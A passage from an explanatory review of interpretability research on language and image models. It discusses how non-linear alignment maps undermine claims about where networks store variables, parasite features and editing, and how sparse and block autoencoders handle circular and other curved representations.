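The theorem shows that such maps exist, but gradient descent might not find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The first left the coordinates unchanged, and training searched for groups of neurons to swap. The second was the usual rotation. The third was a reversible neural network, whose layers alternately add a function of one half of the coordinates to the other half, so subtraction can undo each step.

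The first experiment used the four-object task and a network with three layers of 16 units that solved it with over 99% accuracy. With rotations, the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the early layers well, but its IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as did that of an algorithm that makes only the first comparison separately. When a reversible network replaced the rotations, both algorithms had nearly perfect IIA in all three layers.

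A third algorithm, which just stores a copy of the first object, scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing "yes" or "no". Further tests suggested that the embeddings did contain the object's identity and that the reversible network was too small to use it. The theorem guarantees only that some map exists, so we can learn little about the network being studied from a failed search.

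The researchers then replaced the trained network with one whose weights were still random. The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% at layer 1 in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this network, because it can't do the task. But the fifth assumption mainly ensures correct answers without a swap. After a swap, the map can produce an embedding from which even random later layers give the predicted answer.

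The results were more extreme for language models. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or the second name. Sutter and colleagues tested it in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

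Before training, non-linear maps could align all four models perfectly with this algorithm. After training, only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, could do the task, but non-linear maps also aligned the models with 31 and 70 million parameters with the algorithm. The two smaller models' alignment scores were lower than before training, possibly because the embeddings of small models bunch together late in training, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information.

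### What does "the variable is in layer 1" mean?

With rotations alone, the four-object experiment seems to locate the two comparisons in the early layers. The non-linear maps remove the difference between layers. The result with rotations is still correct, but it shows only that training found rotations that isolate the comparisons in layer 1 and did not find equally good ones in layer 3. Layer 3 also contained the information, in a form that the reversible network could use.

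A claim about where an attribute is stored must therefore specify which maps are allowed, as well as the details that Lee and colleagues require for linear claims. For a non-linear claim, showing that some invertible map can locate the attribute at a given layer adds almost no information, because the theorem guarantees that such a map exists at any layer with enough room.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that a network and an algorithm can respond identically to corresponding interventions without this showing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Showing where requires assigning a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the algorithm. DAS makes this assignment after applying the alignment map, so the groups are only as meaningful as the map.

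Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, every algorithm for the task passes the test. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, researchers face the same unresolved trade-off between accuracy and complexity as with probes.

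### Does the map work on new inputs?

A possible way out of the dilemma is to test the map on new inputs, where a lookup table for the training inputs should fail. Sutter and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it will generalise. In the Pythia experiment, IIA was low when they tested on names that weren't used in training.

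This reply has limits, because the high scores in the main experiments also came from held-out data. In the name task, the maps worked on new sentences as long as the names had appeared in the training data, even for networks that couldn't do the task. The maps had therefore learned something more general than a list of sentences. A test of generalisation is only as strong as the difference between the training and test inputs, so a random split of one dataset may be too easy.

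The 410M model started to learn the name task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network, used as the map, aligned the model almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only as training advanced, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Training seems to reorganise the embeddings so that a simple map is enough. That favours simple maps as evidence of what the network has learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may perform part of the task themselves.

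Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to an earlier argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose definition of implementation, it is trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map aligns the two, but they deny that every such implementation gives a good explanation of the network's behaviour.

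Their main example uses the same four-object task. Let p be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let q be the same for the second pair. The answer is "yes" when the product pq is +1. One circuit computes p and q, then multiplies them. Another computes p and, directly from all four objects, pq, so no part of it stores q by itself. But the map

φ(p, pq) = (p, p × pq) = (p, q)

recovers q, because p² = 1. If we swap p through this map, the second circuit's state changes from (p_base, p_base q_base) to (p_source, p_source q_base). Its output is then exactly what the first circuit's algorithm predicts. The map is invertible and very simple, yet many people would deny that the second circuit makes the second comparison separately.

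Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. We usually want to explain more than the answers we have already observed. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child has a general procedure for comparing pairs, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the child or network works gives us no reason to expect this.

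There is some evidence that simple alignments help with such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model has to determine whether a price lies between two numbers, and the altered versions change the currency to Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

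Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps with reversible networks. In the four-object experiments, this was true only for the algorithm that copies the first object, so the difficulty of finding such maps gives less protection than Geiger and colleagues suggest. Their emphasis on new inputs is more persuasive, though it doesn't identify one class of maps that suits all purposes. They expect the right restriction to depend on the system and the task.

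### What an imperfect score hides

A single IIA score also doesn't show which inputs an alignment works for. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions of the form "(A and B) or C", where each part is true half the time. DAS located the final answer almost perfectly at the last word position. It also found an earlier location, in layer 7, with an IIA of about 0.78.

To interpret that score, Li and colleagues checked which pairs of inputs could exchange values successfully in both directions, and grouped the inputs accordingly. This gave two groups, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. Exchanges worked well within each group but badly between them.

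This is what we would expect if the early location contains only C. A swap there leaves the base's value of "A and B" unchanged. If that value is the same in both inputs, the swap always gives the predicted answer. If it differs, the swap works only when the source's C is true, which is half the time. For random pairs, "A and B" has the same value with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so the expected IIA is

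0.625 + 0.375 × 0.5 ≈ 0.81.

This is close to the observed score. The early location therefore contains part of the calculation, and it would be wrong to interpret the 0.78 as evidence of a noisy copy of the final answer. Li and colleagues used the grouping to add "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and with DAS they then found that variable almost perfectly at another position in the same layer.

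### Swaps that create a connection

Restricting DAS to rotations doesn't make it safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) recounts a dispute that began when Makelov and others described an "interpretability illusion". The illusion requires two directions in the embedding. One varies with the attribute, but later layers don't use it. The other stays constant on ordinary inputs, but moving the embedding along it would change the output.

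Suppose the first coordinate is −1 or +1 depending on the attribute, and the second is always 0. The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). If we replace the base's sum of coordinates with the source's and keep the base's difference, as in the earlier example, the result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1 instead of 0. This makes it look as if the network uses the attribute, although the first coordinate, which varies with the attribute, has no effect on the output in normal operation.

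Wu and others replied that an intervention can be faithful even if it changes something that later layers don't use. For example, a network might encode a variable along (1, 1) while the next layer uses only the second coordinate. A swap along (1, 1) then changes the unused first coordinate too, but the variable does reach the next layer through the second. Atticus Geiger is a co-author of both papers, so the dispute isn't simply between supporters and opponents of DAS.

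In these two examples, you can tell the cases apart by checking whether the second coordinate varies with the attribute on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* describes a harder case, in which both directions are active in normal use but are unrelated. Its example is a false grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are".

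Let the embedding be (g, n), where g is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and n is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. The network chooses the verb from n alone. "The man" is at (−1, −1) and "The woman" at (1, −1). Swapping along a rotated axis can raise n for "The man" to 0 at most, which is exactly on the boundary between "is" and "are". But consider the linear map

φ(g, n) = (g + n, g).

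φ sends "The man" to (−2, −1) and "The woman" to (0, 1). Copying the woman's first coordinate into the man's code gives (0, −1), which φ⁻¹ maps to g = −1 and n = 1, so the network outputs "are". Copying the man's first coordinate into the woman's code gives n = −3, so the network outputs "is". Both swaps fit the false rule perfectly, although the network never uses gender to choose the verb. The first edited embedding also looks normal, because (−1, 1) is where "The men" would be.

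*Parasite Features* calls this a parasite feature and proves that linear maps can produce one whenever the two directions exist and the groups of embeddings are compact enough relative to the distances between them. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. The researchers looked for examples in trained models, using a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates. In Pythia 1B, such maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number. Rotations alone had some effect but were less consistent.

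The paper's second example, the carry in two-digit addition, is more plausible. To add 27 and 64, one adds 7 and 4, writes down 1 and carries 1 to the tens. If we replace this carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is zero, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. An interpretability benchmark had included the carry as a proposed variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations had failed to align it, but the slightly richer maps succeeded.

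There are several reasons to doubt that the researchers found a carry that the model uses. When they moved embeddings to many points in the learned plane, one direction separated sums with and without a carry, but moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects also changed the verb. They could also link the first direction in the addition task to changes in the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not produce.

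Deleting the plane barely affected addition. Accuracy was 99.1% with nothing deleted, 98.8% with the plane deleted, and 99.12% on average with random planes deleted. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the plane, but it isn't proof, because other parts of a network can compensate for a deletion. GPT-J's number helix, by contrast, passed this test.

A high IIA is therefore evidence that a swap can control the output in the predicted way. To show that the network normally uses the same connection, researchers also need to check what the network does without the swap, whether it still works when they remove the subspace, and whether the alignment holds on substantially different inputs.

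### Finding a fact and changing it

Even a correct location may not be the best place to intervene. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied facts in language models, such as the city where a landmark stands. It used causal tracing, which corrupts the model's embeddings of the landmark's name and then restores the original embeddings in one layer at a time. A layer seems important if restoring it brings back the correct answer. Earlier work had used such results to decide which MLP weights to edit to change the model's answer.

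Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not help them choose which layer to edit when replacing a fact with a new one. Edits often worked at layers where tracing had not located the fact. They also tried other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. For one of these goals, the tracing results were somewhat related to the success of the edits, but the choice of layer predicted success much better.

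Causal tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an existing answer. An edit only has to produce a new answer, and it can do this at a different layer, because each transformer layer adds its output to an embedding that later layers take as input. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited weights, and the best weights to change may not be the ones that tracing identifies.

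## Can curved structure be found without labels?

Probes, erasers and alignment maps all start from a named attribute. To look for attributes nobody has thought of, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which train on embeddings alone. Researchers found circles of days and months in GPT-2 through a search that started from a sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of N entries, usually many more than the embedding has coordinates. An encoder computes an activation for each entry,

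f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e),

where x is the embedding and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the embedding as

x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is one entry's direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f).

S is either the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) or the number of activations above zero. It pushes most activations to zero for any given input. TopK autoencoders have no penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations, while JumpReLU autoencoders set every activation below a learned threshold to zero. After training, researchers work out what an entry represents by looking at the inputs that activate it.

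An entry can only add a longer or shorter copy of one fixed vector. That works for an attribute that varies in degree, such as a cheerful tone. But when the days of the week lie on a circle, changing Monday to Thursday changes the embedding's direction instead of its length, and no single entry can represent that change.

### What happens to a circle

Suppose the embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary has k evenly spaced directions, with one active at a time. The error is largest for a point halfway between two neighboring directions, at an angle of π/k from each. The best activation for either direction is cos(π/k), which leaves an error of sin(π/k).

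| Directions k | Worst error with one active | Average sum of activations with two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 1.05 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.01 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 1.003 |

An attribute with one degree of freedom is therefore split across dozens of entries. Each entry responds to a short arc of the circle, so none represents the whole attribute. Researchers call this tiling.

If two entries can be active together, the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and their opposites are enough to rebuild every point exactly. Adding more directions still reduces the L1 penalty. A point at 45° needs two activations of 0.71, which add up to 1.41, whereas an entry pointing straight at it needs only an activation of 1. The last column gives the average sum of activations when the two nearest directions rebuild each point exactly. This average keeps falling towards 1 as entries are added, so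 each further set lowers the loss a little.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove general versions of both results. If a feature varies in all directions within a d-dimensional subspace and at most m entries can be active, with m less than d, the number of entries needed for an error of ε grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d − m)/m). For a circle with one active entry, the exponent is 1, so halving the error doubles the number of entries, roughly as in the table. For a six-dimensional feature with one active entry, the exponent is 5, so halving the error takes 32 times as many. Their result about the L1 penalty doesn't extend to TopK, which doesn't penalize the sum of the activations.

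Tiling also occurs in language models, though less neatly. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the ideal case, called capture, a small fixed group of entries spans the whole manifold. In shattering, different entries cover separate pieces. The researchers mostly found a mixture of the two, called dilution, in which many overlapping entries cover the manifold together and no small group spans it. For years, some entries responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Dalili and Mahdavi found 77 entries that respond to the names of the twelve months in Mistral 7B.

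### Does tiling crowd out other attributes?

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, so those that tile a common manifold are unavailable for rarer attributes. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing N entries between features. They minimise

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ),

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when it has nᵢ entries. An on-off feature with a direction of its own needs one entry and gains nothing from a second. If all features are like this, the autoencoder learns the N most common ones.

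On a manifold, the loss may keep falling slowly as the autoencoder assigns more entries to it, in proportion to n^(−β) for n entries. Suppose all features behave this way and the frequency of the i-th most common is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). If β is smaller than α, the number of features learned grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of entries. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many entries would find only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number of features found. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and the others were on-off, and an autoencoder with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

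It is unclear whether real autoencoders behave like this. On artificial data from hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05, low enough to be a problem. But when they also let the distance from the centre vary, the loss stopped improving after about two entries per dimension, one for each end of each axis. They consider this case more realistic because attributes vary in strength as well as in value; the day circle, for example, is part of a cone.

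Their estimate of α is less convincing. They put it at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly activation frequencies fall from common to rare entries in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The measured slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which would make α negative by their own formula. Their more useful finding is that few entries in that model have a near-identical neighbour, although dense tiling should produce many. The 77 entries for months are hard to interpret, but they are far below the scale of the simulation.

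### Each design can pick out only some shapes

The rule for activating entries also limits what an autoencoder can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of embedding space where a given entry is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so if three clusters of embeddings lie at 0, 1 and 3 along a line, no entry can isolate the middle one. TopK activates only the entries with the largest values, which lets it separate clusters by angle, but it activates the same number of entries for every input. In a test with clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when the number of active entries exceeded the cluster's dimension.

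Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, which measures an embedding's distance from a set of learned points and activates entries for the closest ones. In a two-dimensional test, its best entry isolated a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, with an F1 score (which counts both misses and false alarms) of 1.0. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored at most 0.5. Some SpaDE entries also matched parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on artificial sentences. However, SpaDE would presumably still tile a circle with many entries, because its entries are tied to points, and in one test it split a single cluster in two.

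### What autoencoders fail to rebuild

If dictionaries handle curves badly, their errors may contain some of the evidence. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error x − x̂ for hundreds of autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear regression on the embedding x explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance. The linearly predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains attributes the smaller dictionaries had not learned.

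The rest, called nonlinear error, was about the same size in the middle layers across dictionaries of very different sizes with similar numbers of active entries. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, while one trained on the linear error left 54% unexplained and had entries that were easier to interpret. Restoring either part of the error improved the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

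Curved attributes that the dictionary has tiled don't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. A tiled circle would produce some of it. With eight directions and one active at a time, the error switches sides as the point moves from one arc to the next, and linear regression can predict only about 5% of it. But a larger dictionary should tile the circle more finely and reduce the error, and the nonlinear error did not shrink. A poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause either. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and searched for better activations for each embedding, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, while the nonlinear part hardly changed. The nonlinear error could consist of curves that the dictionary never learned to tile, or of dense noise with no simple structure.

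### Grouping entries after training

The entries that tile a manifold jointly preserve its shape, so one can train an ordinary autoencoder and then work out which entries belong together. The search that found the circles in GPT-2 grouped entries whose directions had high cosine similarity. Bhalla and colleagues explain that this can fail because entries for the same circle can have low similarity. Two perpendicular entries that span the circle's plane have a similarity of 0, and entries on opposite sides of a tiled circle have a similarity of −1.

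They group entries by when they are active instead. Let sᵢ be +1 if entry i is active and −1 if not. They fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how often entry i is active overall. After allowing for all the other entries, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if entries i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Entries that jointly span a circle have positive couplings, while those that cover separate arcs have negative ones, so a strong coupling of either sign is a reason to put two entries in the same group.

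Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures on nine entries, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the three attributes most clearly, while cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test was small, and they had used labels to choose the entries. Without labels, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, plus one nobody had been looking for that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

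Grouping becomes less reliable when separate attributes tend to occur together. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested two other grouping methods on artificial data. The better method recovered an average of 65% of an attribute's variance when attributes occurred independently and 59% when they were correlated. The other method dropped from 60% to 41%.

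### Building the groups into the autoencoder

The alternative is to make groups the basic units from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions each. In one of their three designs, the directions in a block are perpendicular, and the autoencoder works as follows:

1. Compute the embedding's coordinates along the b directions of every block.
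2. Calculate the length of each block's list of coordinates, which shows how strongly that block's attribute is present.
3. Keep the few blocks with the greatest lengths and set the rest to zero.
4. Rebuild the embedding from all the coordinates of the remaining blocks.

A block whose two directions lie in the plane of a circle gives a point at angle θ the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). This coordinate vector has length 1 for every θ, so the block is equally active all the way round and rebuilds every point exactly. A ReLU would prevent negative coordinates, so the block would cover only a quarter of the circle.

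Fel and colleagues compared methods on artificial embeddings, each the sum of a few lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. They matched each shape to the unit that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that unit recovered.

| Method | Unit | Share of variance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Three block designs | Block of directions | 0.93–0.97 |
| SMixAE | Small group of directions | 0.71 |
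| TopK autoencoder | Single direction | 0.53 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | Local region | 0.38 |

The mixture of factor analysers comes from *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which describes embedding space as a collection of local regions, each with a few directions of variation. The method does badly here because it assigns each embedding to one region, whereas these embeddings are sums of several shapes. When Fel and colleagues added up the contributions of its regions, its score rose to 0.88.

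One test on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, measured how many bits it takes to describe an embedding to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks saves bits because one label covers several directions. For example, choosing any 3 of 12 directions takes log₂ 220, or about 7.8 bits, while choosing one of four blocks of three takes 2 bits. Every block size tested did better than single directions, and blocks of two to four dimensions did best. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they used only about three on average.

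Dalili and Mahdavi developed SASA, a similar method for language models that uses a penalty to determine the number of dimensions in each group. In Mistral 7B, only 8 groups covered the responses to month names, and the dominant group contained a complete ring of months in calendar order. On GPT-2, a few SASA coordinates predicted category membership better than a few coordinates from an ordinary autoencoder of the same size, but SASA reconstructed the embeddings less accurately.

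### Blocks can split too

Jerpelea and Ananthram, who did not develop the block method, tested it on 64 straight and 64 curved features in a 128-dimensional space. A block recovered 77% of a feature's variance on average, whether or not the features were correlated, compared with 36% for an entry of an ordinary autoencoder. Some features were split between two blocks, which captured nearly perpendicular parts of the shape rather than covering different regions of it, as tiles do.

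Changing the number of blocks didn't stop features from splitting across blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Every feature split when eight blocks could be active instead of four. Jerpelea and Ananthram tracked 83 pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks in a pair started to learn the same feature at about the same time, then diverged. They suspect that each block is reinforced for what the other misses, but they don't fully understand the process.

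The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, makes overlapping blocks compete. It goes through the blocks from most to least active and skips any that overlaps too much with one already accepted. If the overlap later becomes large enough, the block with more wins keeps the feature permanently. On correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

Fixed block sizes also cause the opposite problem. A three-dimensional block sometimes held up to three unrelated linear features. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, with four rules for choosing between them, but none of the rules sorted the features into blocks of the right size. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images to guide the training of groups. In a comparison of four methods with 75 groups each, GGF's groups responded most consistently to one specific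 thing, such as baseball gloves.

### Other ways to go beyond single directions

Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which Costa and colleagues proposed in 2025, still use single directions but choose them one at a time. They pick the dictionary direction that best fits the embedding, subtract its contribution, and then pick the direction that best fits the remainder. On a circle with eight directions, the remainder after one step is perpendicular to the chosen direction. The dictionary also contains that perpendicular direction, so a second step rebuilds the point exactly. However, the circle still takes up eight directions, and nothing links them. Jerpelea and Ananthram add that greedy subtraction encourages directions to combine separate features in a new way.

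Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, use autoencoders whose entries respond to products of coordinates. One entry can compute x₁² + x₂², which is the same everywhere on a circle around the origin, so it detects the circle whatever the angle. Another could compute x₁x₂, the product that gives gender in the four-point example. The first entry shows only that the attribute is present, and the attribute's value has to be read from the position within the plane. Their autoencoders rebuilt language model embeddings more accurately than linear ones did.

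*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole embedding space into subspaces without using a dictionary. It looks for the division that minimises the distance from each embedding to its nearest neighbours within each subspace. Suppose the day of the week lies in one plane and the month in another. Among 100 embeddings, nearly every one will have a very close neighbour in each plane, because some other embedding will share its day and some other will share its month. If each subspace mixed the two, a close neighbour would have to match on both day and month. There are 84 such combinations, so fewer embeddings would have one.

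Huang and Hahn report that most of the subspaces are interpretable and consistent, but that the division is too coarse. Some coarseness seems unavoidable, because the subspaces together have only as many dimensions as the embedding. If the network uses superposition, some attributes must share a subspace.

### How to tell whether a recovered shape is real

Researchers know the right answers for artificial data, but they usually build the data to match their method. Both Fel and colleagues and Jerpelea and Ananthram assume that each feature occupies its own small, flat subspace and that an embedding is a sum of a few features. Good results show that training can find this structure when it exists, but they don't show that a network contains it. A three-dimensional block would also miss part of a shape that needs six dimensions, such as the three circles of days.

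A partial exception is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which researchers already knew that certain neurons respond to curves at particular orientations. Single neurons and single autoencoder entries each cover a narrow range of orientations. One block covered all of them and placed them on a closed loop. A circle that goes round once per loop accounts for 59% of the block's variation, one that goes round twice for 18%, and one that goes round three times for 12%. Fel and colleagues conclude that the separate autoencoder entries are an artefact of the method. That is true of the entries, but the network's own neurons also divide up the orientations.

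Agreement between training runs is a useful check, but comparing subspaces is fairer than comparing individual dictionary entries. If we rotate all eight directions of a tiled circle by 20°, the new dictionary is just as good and the plane of the circle stays the same, but none of the entries matches an old one. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom to rotate partly explains why ordinary autoencoders give different dictionaries each time. Dooms and colleagues found that autoencoders with different assumptions about geometry recovered the same subspace with different entries.

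Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. A single block almost always recovered straight lines, spheres, helices and tori, while other shapes were captured by one block in some runs and split across several in others. In at least one run, a single block recovered each feature, so the splits result from training and not from the shapes themselves. Agreement between runs can't rule out a bias they all share, such as a tendency to fill three dimensions.

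Researchers can also test a recovered unit by varying the attribute themselves. Fel and colleagues found a block in DINOv3 that seemed to represent lighting. They then rendered twelve 3D objects while moving an artificial sun around them, and the block's response tracked the lighting consistently across the objects. This confirms that the block responds to lighting, but doesn't show that the network uses the block.

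Researchers have to intervene on embeddings to test whether a structure affects the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues moved embeddings in Llama 3.1 8B between the average embeddings for neighbouring values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the output changed smoothly. But they had used labels to find those averages, so the test is evidence for the manifolds and not for the groups that the Ising method found. They present the group for scientific uncertainty as a hypothesis.

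Jerpelea and Ananthram tested recovered blocks more directly in DINOv3 and CLIP by deleting them from embeddings of labelled photographs and adding them to such embeddings. The blocks affected the features they seemed to represent, but most features were split between several blocks, and the effect was visible only when the researchers deleted many blocks at once.
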